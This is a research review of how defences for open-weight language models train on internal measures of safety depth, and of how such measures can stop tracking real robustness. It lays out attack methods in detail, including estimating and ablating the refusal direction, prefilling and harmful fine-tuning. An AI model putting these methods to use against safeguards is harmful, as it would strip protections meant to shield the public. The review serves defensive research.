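# Goodhart effects when internal measures of safety-training depth become training targets

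## What depth metrics measure and how they become training targets

Safety training teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests. Developers mostly judge the result by sending the model harmful prompts and reading its responses. Researchers have also devised depth metrics, which are measurements inside a model meant to show how firmly the safety training has taken hold. Several recent defences use these metrics as training targets, so that training directly raises or lowers them. If such a defence then scores well on its own metric, the safeguard may be hard to remove, or the model may have come to fit that measurement while remaining easy to break by a route the metric does not cover.

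The question matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. A company that hosts its own model can filter inputs, watch for misuse and withdraw access. Once the weights are public, an attacker has unlimited time to work on the safeguards offline (Brugere, Jiang et al., *INSEP*, 2026). *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal et al., 2026) calls changes to a model's weights or internal representations tampering. Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard withstands such changes.

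### Safety training and the ways around it

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. For safety, they train it on harmful prompts paired with refusals, or train it to prefer a refusal over a harmful reply. Most of what the model learned earlier remains. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) argues from this point that an attacker often doesn't need to teach a model anything harmful, because removing the refusals is enough.

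Harmful fine-tuning removes safeguards by training the model further on examples of compliance. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) undid the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than $0.20. They also found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets weakened safety somewhat.

In prefilling, the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply in an agreeable tone, and the model continues from there. This involves no training, and it often prevents a refusal because refusals nearly always come at the start of a reply.

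Unlike refusal training, unlearning aims to remove a body of knowledge from the model, such as hazardous biology, so that the model has little to reveal even when it complies. Relearning is the return of that knowledge during later fine-tuning, and fast relearning suggests that unlearning never really removed it.

### The refusal direction

Another way to bypass refusal is to change a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. A transformer, the standard design for language models, is a stack of layers. For each token (a word or part of one), it keeps a vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. A direction in the residual stream is a fixed weighted combination of the vector's entries, and each activation lies some distance along it.

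Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that refusal depends largely on a single such direction, now known as the refusal direction, in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Erasing the direction from the residual stream stopped the models from refusing harmful instructions. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones, which shows that the direction can cause refusal as well as accompany it.

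The usual estimate of the direction is the difference in means. A researcher runs harmful and harmless prompts through the model and averages the activations of each group, commonly at the last token of the prompt. With *a* for the harmful average and *b* for the harmless one, the estimate is

r = (a − b) / ‖a − b‖

where the division scales the result to length one. The sample can be small; Kuo and colleagues used 128 prompts of each kind.

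Ablation, which users of open models often call abliteration, is a projection that removes whatever part of an activation lies along r. For an activation h, the product h · r gives that part's size, and ablation replaces h with

h′ = h − (h · r) r

In two dimensions, removing the component of h = (3, 4) along r = (1, 0) leaves (0, 4). Everything at right angles to r is unchanged, which is why an ablated model can still write fluently and answer questions. An attacker with the weights can make the change permanent by applying the same projection to the matrices whose outputs are added to the residual stream.

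*Minionese* (2026), a benchmark study of safety across languages, reviews two later findings that complicate this picture. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found cones of directions, each of which can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated a harmfulness direction, extracted at the instruction, from a refusal direction extracted just after it, and found that an attack can suppress refusal while the activations still represent the input as harmful. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that 11 categories of refusal have 11 distinct directions, that the safety-related directions are closer together, and that some refusal components remain after ablation. The difference in means is therefore one estimate of one direction, and a metric defined along it is more informative about an attacker who uses that estimate than about one who finds another.

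### Why researchers look inside

A model can give safe answers even if safety training has changed little more than the first few words of its replies. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence. The researchers tested models on 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat, a safety-trained model from Meta, began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases. Its base version, which had no safety training, gave harmful replies 68.6% of the time. Starting the base model's replies with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced that rate to 2.1%, so this short prefix alone produced nearly all the safety that an ordinary test would detect.

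In the reverse experiment, Qi and colleagues gave the safety-trained model the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and it went on to produce harmful content 42.1% of the time. With 20 tokens, the rate was 56.1%. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised the rate from 1.5% to 87.9% in six gradient steps (small updates of the weights). Testing the model only on plain requests would not have revealed these weaknesses, because it almost never gave harmful answers to them.

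Depth metrics are meant to detect this kind of fragility before an attacker does. They differ considerably in what they measure in the model, and Qi and colleagues acknowledge that safety may have more than one kind of depth. The table lists six measures that defences are designed to improve. In the last column, a loss is the number that training drives down.

| Measure | What it captures | What defenders infer from a good value | How it becomes a loss |
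|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation resistance | How much refusal remains after ablation | High: refusal does not hang on one removable direction | Ablate the model during training and penalise it for failing to refuse |
| Separability | How well a given readout of the activations, here position along the refusal direction, tells harmful prompts from harmless ones | Low: an attacker cannot estimate a useful direction to remove | Penalise the separation, with further terms that preserve refusals and normal answers |
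| Representation distance | How far activations on harmful inputs lie from those of the original model | High: the internal states behind harmful answers are out of reach | Reward distance on harmful inputs and penalise it on harmless ones |
| Loss after a simulated attack | How harmful the model is after a short attack run inside training | Low: the safeguard survives real fine-tuning | Attack a temporary copy, compute the loss on the copy and update the original to lower it |
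| Curvature of the loss | How sharply the attacker's own training loss bends as the weights change | High: fine-tuning needs small steps, and so many of them | Add a term that favours high curvature, or raise curvature by editing the weights |
| Steps to relearn | How many fine-tuning steps bring back a removed ability | High: the knowledge is gone, or costly to restore | A step count has no usable gradient, so designers optimise a stand-in such as curvature or the loss after a simulated attack |

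Another metric, per-token depth, measures how far into a reply the effect of safety training on the model's word probabilities extends. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) links greater per-token depth to better resistance to prefilling.

Some of these need more explanation than a table cell allows. Brugere and colleagues define separability by projecting each activation onto the refusal direction and then comparing the two groups of projections:

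d = (harmful mean − harmless mean)² / (harmful variance + harmless variance)

If the means are 4 and 0 and each variance is 1, d is 8. Halving every activation would bring the means to 2 and 0 and the variances to 0.25, but d would still be 8. The designers chose the ratio because a loss built on the raw gap between the means would fall if the model merely made its activations smaller, which would not make an attack any harder.

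Kuo and colleagues describe how TAR, a defence against harmful fine-tuning, trains on the loss after a simulated attack. Each round of training applies several steps of a harmful fine-tuning attack to the current weights, then computes a tamper-resistance loss on the attacked model. This loss is high when the attacked model prefers the harmful reply to the refusal. Training then updates the weights as they stood before the attack. Attacks used in training this way are training attacks, and those never used in training are held-out attacks. Training for ablation resistance works the same way, with ablation as the training attack. Success against a training attack shows little more than that the training objective was met, so most of the evidence about robustness has to come from held-out attacks.

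Curvature affects how much training an attacker needs. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) starts from the standard result that the largest safe step size in gradient descent is roughly 1/L, where L is a bound on how fast the slope of the loss can change. A larger L forces smaller steps. The paper measures curvature by the largest singular value of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. L is always at least as large as this value. The paper's method raises the value with a single edit of the weights, adding compensating layers so that the model's outputs stay the same. Although this involves no training, the measure works like a training target because the designer changes the model specifically to raise it.

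The number of steps to relearn depends heavily on the attacker's settings, although it seems the simplest of the six measures. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model that had undergone RMU, an unlearning method, and tracked its accuracy on questions about hazardous biology. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, 510 steps raised accuracy from 0.259 to 0.558. At ten times that rate, 30 steps raised it to 0.634. A defender who reported only the slower run would make the model seem much more resistant to relearning than it is.

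### Goodhart's law

The worry about training on any of these measures is an instance of Goodhart's law from economics, popularly worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The British economist Charles Goodhart originally argued in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government uses it for control. Central banks had targeted certain monetary measures, which then stopped tracking what had made them useful. The popular wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities. Those audits examined how institutions provided for teaching more than whether students learned, and a university can improve its provision without much change in learning.

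Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI*, argue that machine learning is unusually vulnerable to Goodhart's law because training a neural network means optimising a measure. An official working towards a target can notice when meeting it has become pointless, but gradient descent changes the weights in whatever way lowers the loss, including ways nobody intended.

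Training on a depth metric makes a high score weaker evidence of depth. If a model was not trained for ablation resistance, a high score is some sign that refusal is spread through the network. After such training, the same score could instead mean that the model learned an easier way to survive that particular ablation. Goodhart's law does not settle which explanation is right, because training on a measure can also improve what it is supposed to track, as studying for a well-made exam can teach the subject. Researchers can distinguish the two explanations only with tests that the training did not prepare the model for.

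### How researchers score a defence under attack

The most common score in such tests is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers under an attack. The rate depends on the judge that decides which replies count as harmful. Qi, Panda and colleagues count a reply only if GPT-4 gives it the highest of five harmfulness ratings, whereas Kuo and colleagues use a smaller model that returns yes or no. Percentages from different papers are therefore hard to compare, though comparisons within a paper are usually sound.

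A harm score is finer-grained. Hossain and colleagues use StrongREJECT, a classifier that rates each reply from 0 to 1 on how fully it complies and how specific and convincing it is.

Either score can mislead when the model is damaged. A model that replies to everything with gibberish has a low attack success rate, and Brugere and colleagues warn that harm classifiers count evasive or incoherent text as safe. Researchers therefore add a utility benchmark, a test of ordinary ability such as MMLU-Pro, which covers general knowledge and reasoning. Hossain and colleagues also use MMLU-Pro to screen attacks. They count an attack only if the model's score drops by no more than 10% from its level before the attack, since a damaged model that agrees to every request offers little practical help.

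An adaptive evaluation is a test in which the evaluator chooses and tunes attacks with knowledge of the defence. Hossain and colleagues approximate one by running 40 trials of each attack on each model with different settings and reporting the most harmful result within the utility limit. An experiment by Kuo and colleagues on SEAM, another defence against harmful fine-tuning, shows how much tuning matters. They ablated the defended model at each of its 32 layers and at three strengths, for a total of 96 configurations. One configuration picked at random succeeded on 4% of the prompts in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. When they tried every configuration and counted a prompt as answered if any of them worked, the success rate was 96%. This way of counting favours the attacker, but a single configuration chosen beforehand on separate prompts still reached 84%.

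Published claims show a similar gap. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues, who found that papers on tampering defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of adversarial fine-tuning. When other teams attacked the defences, the best ones lasted several hundred steps.

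## Why a better score need not mean a more robust model

The gap between a defence's claimed and observed resistance arises partly because developers train it against a few attacks, while attackers may use any attack.

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, define robustness by the worst case, the largest change in a model's output that any permitted attack can produce. The same idea applies to tampering. Call a model's true vulnerability R, the highest harm score that any feasible attack achieves:

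R = max of harm(a) over all feasible attacks a

"Feasible" needs some limit, such as a compute budget and the condition that the model still works afterwards, because an attacker without limits can get around almost any defence. The trained measure, M, is the same maximum over a smaller set:

M = max of harm(a) over the training attacks only

Every training attack is also a feasible attack, so M can never exceed R. If H is the highest harm score among the held-out attacks, then

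R = max(M, H)

and driving M to zero leaves R equal to H. The training loss contains no term for H, which may fall along with M, stay where it was or rise.

Invented harm scores for two defences show how much this can matter:

| | Before training | Narrow defence | Broad defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 (used in training) | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Attack 2 (held out) | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Attack 3 (held out) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
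| M | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| R | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.35 |

The narrow defence improves M by 0.75 but R by only 0.05, because an attacker can switch to attack 3. The broad defence improves M by less and R by 0.45. A developer who compared them on M would release the worse one. Averaging over all three attacks would still make the narrow defence look better than it is. Its mean harm falls from 0.75 to 0.49, but an attacker who picks the best method gets 0.75. As Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, one successful attack is enough to show that a defence fails, so a defender has to show that no attack succeeds.

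Reported scores can be further from R than M is. Finding the most harmful version of each training attack usually takes too long during a training run, so developers use a faster approximation that tends to understate M. Some depth metrics aren't harm scores. Ablation resistance and the loss after a simulated attack at least measure an attacked model's behavior, but representation distance, separability and curvature describe geometry, and no inequality relates them to harm. A model can improve on any of these geometric metrics while its harm score under every attack stays the same.

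Researchers can't close the gap by calculating R directly. Schwinn and colleagues explain that a successful attack proves only that the worst case is at least that bad. Showing that it is no worse requires certification, a mathematical proof that covers every permitted attack. Most certification methods never scaled to large image datasets, and language models are bigger and their inputs far more varied. Robustness figures for language-model safeguards therefore depend on which attacks someone has tried.

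### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

The inequality shows that M and R can diverge, but not why training would cause this. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) say a Goodhart effect occurs when the statistical relationship between a goal and the proxy used to pursue it collapses under optimisation. They describe four kinds, each of which can be illustrated with a hypothetical depth metric.

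Regressional effects arise when a proxy equals the goal plus random error, because picking the highest score also favors errors that raise the score. Suppose a developer saves 20 versions of a model during training and releases the one with the highest ablation resistance on a small set of prompts. If true resistance and measurement error are normally distributed with equal variance, a version that scores 10 points above average will typically be only 5 points better than average. Choosing the top scorer is still sensible, but its score overestimates its true resistance. Errors with heavier tails are more dangerous. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the proxy and the goal correlate negatively among the top scores. The very best scores then come mostly from rare, huge errors.

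In an extremal effect, optimisation pushes a system into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional effects to interpolation and extremal effects to extrapolation, and notes that extremal effects are harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply.

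Representation distance could fail in this way. Among ordinary models, a larger distance on harmful inputs might well mean that the model has lost the states it needs for harmful answers. Training with a loss that rewards distance without limit can push distance far beyond the range found in those models. Most transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard size before each layer processes it, so multiplying an activation of (3, 4) by ten moves it 45 units without changing the next layer's input. At such extremes, distance would mostly reflect the size of the activations, which has little to do with harm.

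Causal Goodhart effects arise when the designer changes the proxy by a route that bypasses the goal. In the earlier separability example, group means of 4 and 0 with variances of 1 gave a ratio of 8. Training could cut the ratio to 1 by raising both variances to 8 and leaving the means alone. The groups would then overlap and the score would improve, but an attacker who averaged 128 prompts of each kind could still estimate the gap of 4 between the means with a standard error of about 0.35. The refusal direction would therefore be nearly as easy to find as before. Low separability might have accompanied robustness in models that weren't trained for it, but lowering it this way does little to protect the model.

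The adversarial Goodhart effect involves another agent with its own aims. For example, a developer might publish a model with high ablation resistance, along with its training method. An attacker reads that training used the difference in means to estimate the refusal direction, and estimates it another way. The published score is still correct for the attack it covers, but it no longer predicts harm because people now use attacks it doesn't cover.

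Of the four kinds, only adversarial effects need an attacker. Selection pressure alone can produce regressional and extremal effects, and the designer's intervention alone can produce causal ones. A metric can therefore stop tracking robustness during training, before anyone attacks the model. Gradient descent doesn't count as an adversary because it has no competing goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which examines training against a learned stand-in for human ratings, did not expect adversarial effects in its experiments because its models were too weak to manipulate the stand-in on purpose. It warns that more capable systems may do so. It also expected causal effects to look like regressional ones in its data, so a score curve may not show which kind is present.

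*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, an online essay, argues that the "adversarial" category is too broad to be very useful and that "regressional" doesn't match what Goodhart's law originally described. But the taxonomy's distinction between selecting and intervening has direct practical use for depth metrics. A developer who measures several finished models and releases the one with the best score is only selecting, while one who puts the metric into the loss is intervening. Intervening adds the risk of causal Goodhart effects, and gradient descent applies far more optimization pressure than a choice among 20 candidates.

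### What happened with image classifiers

Researchers on image classifiers met these problems years before anyone trained language models on depth metrics. An adversarial example is an image with a change too small for a person to notice that makes a classifier give the wrong label. The main defence, adversarial training, looks for the most damaging small change δ to each training image x and then updates the weights θ to reduce the loss on the changed image:

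minimise over θ the average of [ max of loss(x + δ) over |δ| ≤ ε ]

Here ε limits the size of the change. Training on the loss after a simulated attack has the same structure, except that the attack changes the model's weights instead of an image.

Most strong attacks on classifiers follow the gradient, which indicates how to change each pixel to raise the loss. A defence can therefore pass a test by making the gradient useless, even though images that fool the classifier remain as close to the original as before. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, all presented as resisting an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on what they call obfuscated gradients, which are missing or wrong, random, or numerically unusable. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly, and four of the seven classifiers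 fell to 0% accuracy when the defence was used on its own.

One of these attacks needed only a small adjustment to work against defences that cleaned up each image with a step that had no usable gradient. Because the cleaned image looked almost the same as the original, the researchers ran the step normally but calculated gradients as if it changed nothing. The approximate gradient was good enough to find images that fooled the model.

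The best-known form of adversarial training kept 47% accuracy under attack in the same study on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. So the most durable defence in the group was one that trained directly on a worst-case measure. Athalye and colleagues add that it gives limited protection when the attacker measures the size of a change differently. *Review and Outlook*, a researcher's blog essay, argues more harshly that robustness to small changes became a Goodharted target, and that the field learned almost nothing about other kinds of failure from succeeding at it.

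#### A robustness score without attacks

Dependence on particular attacks was already a known weakness. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, noted that adversarially trained networks can remain vulnerable to unseen attacks, and proposed a score called CLEVER that uses no attack at all. It starts from a sound piece of mathematics. If the correct label leads a rival label by some margin, and L is the fastest rate at which that margin can change nearby, then

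smallest change that lets the rival win ≥ margin / L

If the margin is 2 and the steepest slope, L, is 4, no change smaller than 0.5 can switch the label to the rival class. L is hard to find, so CLEVER estimates it by sampling gradients at random points around the image and applying extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima.

In a reply later that year, *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". He described a classifier modified to round each pixel value to a fixed grid, for instance one with 255 steps. Images look the same and the classifier is as fragile as before, but its output is flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps. Random samples miss the jumps, so every sampled gradient is zero and the model gets a CLEVER score that indicates high robustness. The theory behind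 the score excludes functions with jumps, so Goodfellow also considered very steep ramps, which the theory allows. Random samples can still miss these almost every time, and the user would get no warning that the score had failed.

A later extension of CLEVER covers classifiers with non-differentiable input steps. Weng and colleagues had some evidence for the metric, since CLEVER scores agreed with the size of the changes that strong attacks needed. But they also reported better scores for networks with defensive distillation, a defence that stronger attacks defeated. The higher scores may have reflected a small real gain in robustness, but the networks were not secure. Curvature has a similar weakness in principle as a depth metric. It describes the loss close to the current weights, so a designer can raise it without moving harmful weights any further away.

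#### Catastrophic overfitting

CLEVER's designers used it only as a measurement. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, show what can happen when training uses a narrow attack. Searching for the worst change to every image is slow, so they trained with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves each pixel once by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss. They tested the classifiers with projected gradient descent (PGD), a much stronger attack that takes many small steps, here 50 from each of ten random starting points.

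When FGSM started from the unaltered image during training, the classifier's accuracy was 85.18% on ordinary photographs and 0.00% under PGD. Starting from a random nearby point gave 85.32% on ordinary photographs and 44.01% under PGD. When the single step was too large, accuracy under PGD fell back to 0.00%, even with the random start.

Wong and colleagues call the collapse catastrophic overfitting, and it can happen within a couple of passes through the training data. They attribute it to taking one full step from the original image, which shifts each pixel by the maximum amount or not at all, so the classifier learns to resist those shifts and fails on the values between them. When they ran PGD on a collapsed model, the damaging changes tended to fall in that middle range. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reviews a related explanation, in which the classifier learns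 to make its gradient misleading, so FGSM no longer finds damaging images.

*Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) describes how accuracy against FGSM rises rapidly during the collapse while accuracy against PGD drops to nearly zero. In the notation above, M improves while R gets much worse, whereas the narrow defence in the table left R slightly better than before. These classifiers had been reasonably robust earlier in training and lost that robustness through more training on the same measure. The problem is still a concern, and *SORA* (2026) includes plain FGSM training as a baseline for judging whether newer methods avoid it.

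The same paper also contains the best evidence that training against a weak attack can produce real robustness. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Wong and colleagues trained networks small enough that they could calculate the worst case exactly and so check R itself, which is rarely possible. For changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, verified accuracy was 96.8% with FGSM training from random starts and 96.7% with PGD training, which needs more computation. They conclude that training attacks can be weak provided that their examples span the whole range of changes open to an attacker. That condition is hard to meet for an open-weight language model, because attackers can rewrite prompts, edit activations and retrain the weights.

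#### Adaptive attacks and the move to language models

By 2020 nearly all new classifier defences came with tests against adaptive attacks, up from about a third in 2018. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still circumvented all thirteen recent defences they studied. They used well-known tools, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the papers that proposed the defences. Many of those papers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without redesigning it for the new one.

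Tramèr and colleagues found that some evaluations of defences optimised a loss that was a poor proxy for attack success, so even a perfect optimiser could have missed a working attack. They also found that several defences combining adversarial training with another technique were less robust than adversarial training alone. They explain that a model won't resist strong attacks if the attack used in its training fails to find damaging examples reliably. They consider the evidence for the added techniques inadequate but don't dismiss the techniques themselves, some of which might help in another form.

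The same pattern appeared in language models. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defences against jailbreaks, which get a model to break its own rules, and prompt injections, which hide instructions in material that the model reads. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. None held up, including those trained on a varied set of attacks in the expectation that this would generalise to unseen ones. The researchers assumed attackers with plenty of compute, and their results show whether a defence can fail, not how much effort a typical attacker would need. Their attacks worked only through the model's inputs, whereas someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can also change its weights.

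Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that R is harder to estimate for language models than it was for classifiers. An attack on a classifier had a clear goal and a fixed limit on how much the input could change. For a language model, almost any input might draw out a harmful answer, no formal loss captures harm, and people still find better attacks than automated searches do. A low measured attack success rate can therefore mean either that the safeguard is strong or that the search for attacks was weak.

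### The case for internal targets

Training on an internal measure may still work despite this history. Ordinary safety training can fail in unfamiliar situations, as prefilling shows. If every harmful answer to some class of requests depends on a particular internal state, a loss on that state could constrain the model even on prompts that nobody thought to test. Rando and colleagues report a related view that preventing jailbreaks may be conceptually simpler than stopping adversarial examples. A developer wants to prevent a behaviour in every context, whereas a classifier must still be able to give every label when it is correct.

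A second argument is that the meaning of a better score depends on how closely the measured feature is tied to the cause of the behaviour. Critics of training on interpretability tools, which are used to inspect what a model is computing, say that it mostly teaches the model to evade the tools. Others reply that the danger depends on how easily the model can hide or re-encode the feature while still using it. If a metric detects only an incidental trace of harmful processing, gradient descent can remove the trace and leave the processing intact. But if it measures a step that the harmful behaviour requires, hiding that step would break the behaviour, so the easiest way to lower the loss would be to remove the behaviour, as the designer wants.

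The refusal direction is a better training target than a mere correlate of refusal because it can cause refusal. But it appears to be only one of several causes, and training a model to do well along that direction may leave the others vulnerable to attack. Each defence has to be tested to establish whether its metric is close enough to what causes the behaviour, since a designer's explanation of the mechanism isn't sufficient evidence.

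Lowering M can also be useful in practice even when H barely moves. Ablation takes no training and little computing power. If it is the only attack that someone with few resources can carry out, M and R are nearly equal for that person. Blocking ablation would stop them and push others towards slower methods. The claim that this hinders some attackers is much weaker than a claim of general tamper resistance, so it needs less evidence.

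If a depth metric tracks a real cause of robustness, training on it should lower harm under held-out attacks that work by other means but depend on the same internal feature. That result would match the broad defence in the table. If the model has only fitted the measurement, the gains should come mostly on the training attack and its close variants, and other measures of the same property should not improve. For separability, a new classifier trained on the activations might still easily distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones after the original readout no longer does.

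If the model is becoming more robust, M and the harm from held-out attacks should fall together as training continues. A widening gap between them would suggest that the model is fitting the measure instead. In the image work, such a gap could appear so suddenly that Wong and colleagues checked for it during training by running a five-step PGD attack on a single batch of images. To help show where any improvement came from, the model can be compared with one that had the same amount of ordinary safety training but no internal term in its loss. If both resist held-out attacks equally well, the internal term has improved only the score.

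## Training refusal to survive removal of the refusal direction

Ablation resistance probably takes less compute to train on than any other depth metric, because simulating the attack requires only a few dozen prompts and a projection, without the search that adversarial training usually needs. Three defences include ablation in training: ReFAT, DeepRefusal and abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). A fourth, extended refusal, aims for ablation resistance by changing how refusals are written and never simulates an attack. It is a useful comparison because its score after ablation can't come from training on that ablation.

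### How training simulates ablation

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues proposed ReFAT after studying ordinary jailbreaks in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024). They took harmful prompts that four attacks had successfully disguised and compared the model's activations before and after the disguise. For each attack, the average shift pointed roughly opposite to the refusal direction. When they reset the component along that direction to its usual value for undisguised harmful prompts, the attacks largely stopped working. If many jailbreaks suppress the same direction, removing it during training might simulate all of them.

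ReFAT fine-tunes a model as follows:

1. Run 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts through the current model and compute the difference in means at each layer.
2. Give the model a harmful prompt and, half of the time, remove that direction from the residual stream in the later layers.
3. Compute a loss that is high when the model assigns a low probability to a refusal.
4. Add the ordinary loss on helpful answers to harmless prompts, with nothing removed.
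5. Update the weights and repeat, estimating the direction afresh every four updates.

With p for the probability of ablation, the loss is

L = − p · log P(refusal | harmful prompt, direction removed)
  − (1 − p) · log P(refusal | harmful prompt)
  − log P(helpful answer | harmless prompt)

Suppose a model refuses with probability 0.9 normally and 0.1 when the direction is ablated. With p at 0.5, the first term, which covers the ablated case, contributes 1.15 to the loss and the second only 0.05, so nearly all the training pressure is on refusing under ablation. The finished model runs without ablation. Training needs about 1.5 times as many forward passes as ordinary fine-tuning. R2D2, an older defence that searches for adversarial prompts during training, needs more than 2,500 forward passes per step.

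DeepRefusal, introduced in *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), differs mainly in using a single refusal direction that is computed before training and kept fixed. During training, layers and tokens are selected at random, and the component along this direction is removed wherever both are selected. With both probabilities at 0.5, this affects about a quarter of all layer and token positions on any given pass. The training data also include harmful replies cut off after 20 to 25 tokens, which the model has to follow with a refusal.

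ART, which Kuo and colleagues proposed in May 2026, alters weights instead of activations. It estimates a direction at every layer, makes a copy of the model with that direction projected out of the layer's output matrices, and measures how much likelier harmful replies become. It keeps the copy from the most damaging layer and computes

loss = − log C(harmful replies, ablated copy) + 2 · C(safe replies, original model)

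where C is the cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability of each token. (A small constant inside the logarithm keeps it finite.) The first term falls as harmful replies become less likely in the ablated copy. Raising C from 2 to 4 lowers it by 0.69, and so does raising C from 4 to 8. ART then applies the gradient computed on the ablated copy to the original weights, and chooses the most damaging layer again every ten steps.

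ReFAT and DeepRefusal train the model to refuse when its refusal direction is ablated. ART trains the ablated model only to make harmful text unlikely, and the second term of its objective applies to the original model. An ablated ART model could therefore satisfy the objective by refusing, giving a vague non-answer or writing nonsense.

Extended refusal changes the training text. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suspected that refusal is easy to remove because refusals are short and formulaic, which concentrates the signal in one direction. They had GPT-4o write longer refusals to 4,289 harmful prompts. Each response contained a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and an ethical explanation. They fine-tuned models on these responses and 5,711 ordinary instruction-answer pairs.

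| Defence | What training alters | Direction removed in training | What lowers the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReFAT | Activations on harmful prompts, half of the time | Estimated afresh every four updates, one per layer | Refusal by the altered model |
| DeepRefusal | Activations at random layers and tokens | One direction, fixed before training | Refusal by the altered model, including after a harmful opening |
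| ART | The weights of one layer in a copy | Estimated at each layer, with the most damaging layer kept | Harmful replies becoming unlikely in the copy |
| Extended refusal | Nothing | None | Long, explained refusals by the ordinary model |

### What the designers found

ReFAT lowered the success rate of ablation from 53.3% to 10.4% on Llama-3-8B, from 85.6% to 21.1% on Mistral-7B and from 92.8% to 18.8% on Gemma-7B. When Yu and colleagues trained each model on the same refusals without the ablation step, the rate was 50.8% on Llama, 70.0% on Mistral and 44.2% on Gemma. The extra safety data therefore explain very little of the improvement on Llama but about two-thirds of it on Gemma.

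ReFAT also reduced the success of attacks that were not used in training. On Llama, the success rate fell from 27.1% to 13.3% for GCG, which searches for a string of tokens to append to the prompt, and from 29.9% to 11.5% for PAIR, in which a second model repeatedly rewrites the request. Ordinary refusal training barely changed either rate. This is good evidence that ReFAT improved more than its own metric, although LAT, another form of adversarial training, lowered GCG's success rate further, to 9.1%. LAT searches for damaging changes to the residual stream instead of treating removal of the refusal direction as the worst case, and attacks that ablated that direction still succeeded 45.0% of the time after LAT training.

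Some of the GCG prompts that still worked on the ReFAT model made it respond in Italian or slang. Yu and colleagues suggest estimating the direction from more varied prompts, since their harmless set contained little such text. In their preliminary experiments, training for more than one pass through the data raised average attack success, which they attribute to overfitting.

DeepRefusal achieved even stronger results on some models, cutting the success rate of ablation attacks from 92.5% to 0.2% on Llama-3-8B and from 78.9% to 0.0% on Gemma-7B. Xie and colleagues report an overall reduction of about 95% across the attacks they tested. Exceptions include an attack that disguises requests as programming tasks, which still succeeded 73.5% of the time on Mistral-7B.

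They ran ablation in two ways, and the difference between them is informative. One attack removes the direction computed on the original model, which is the direction that DeepRefusal's training removes. The other estimates a new direction from the defended model, as a real attacker could. On Llama-2-7B the first attack succeeded 0.0% of the time and the second 36.9%. Xie and colleagues also varied the probability of ablation during training on Llama-3-8B:

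| Ablation probability in training | Success with the original direction | Success with a new estimate | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.6% | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 56.6% | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 11.1% | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

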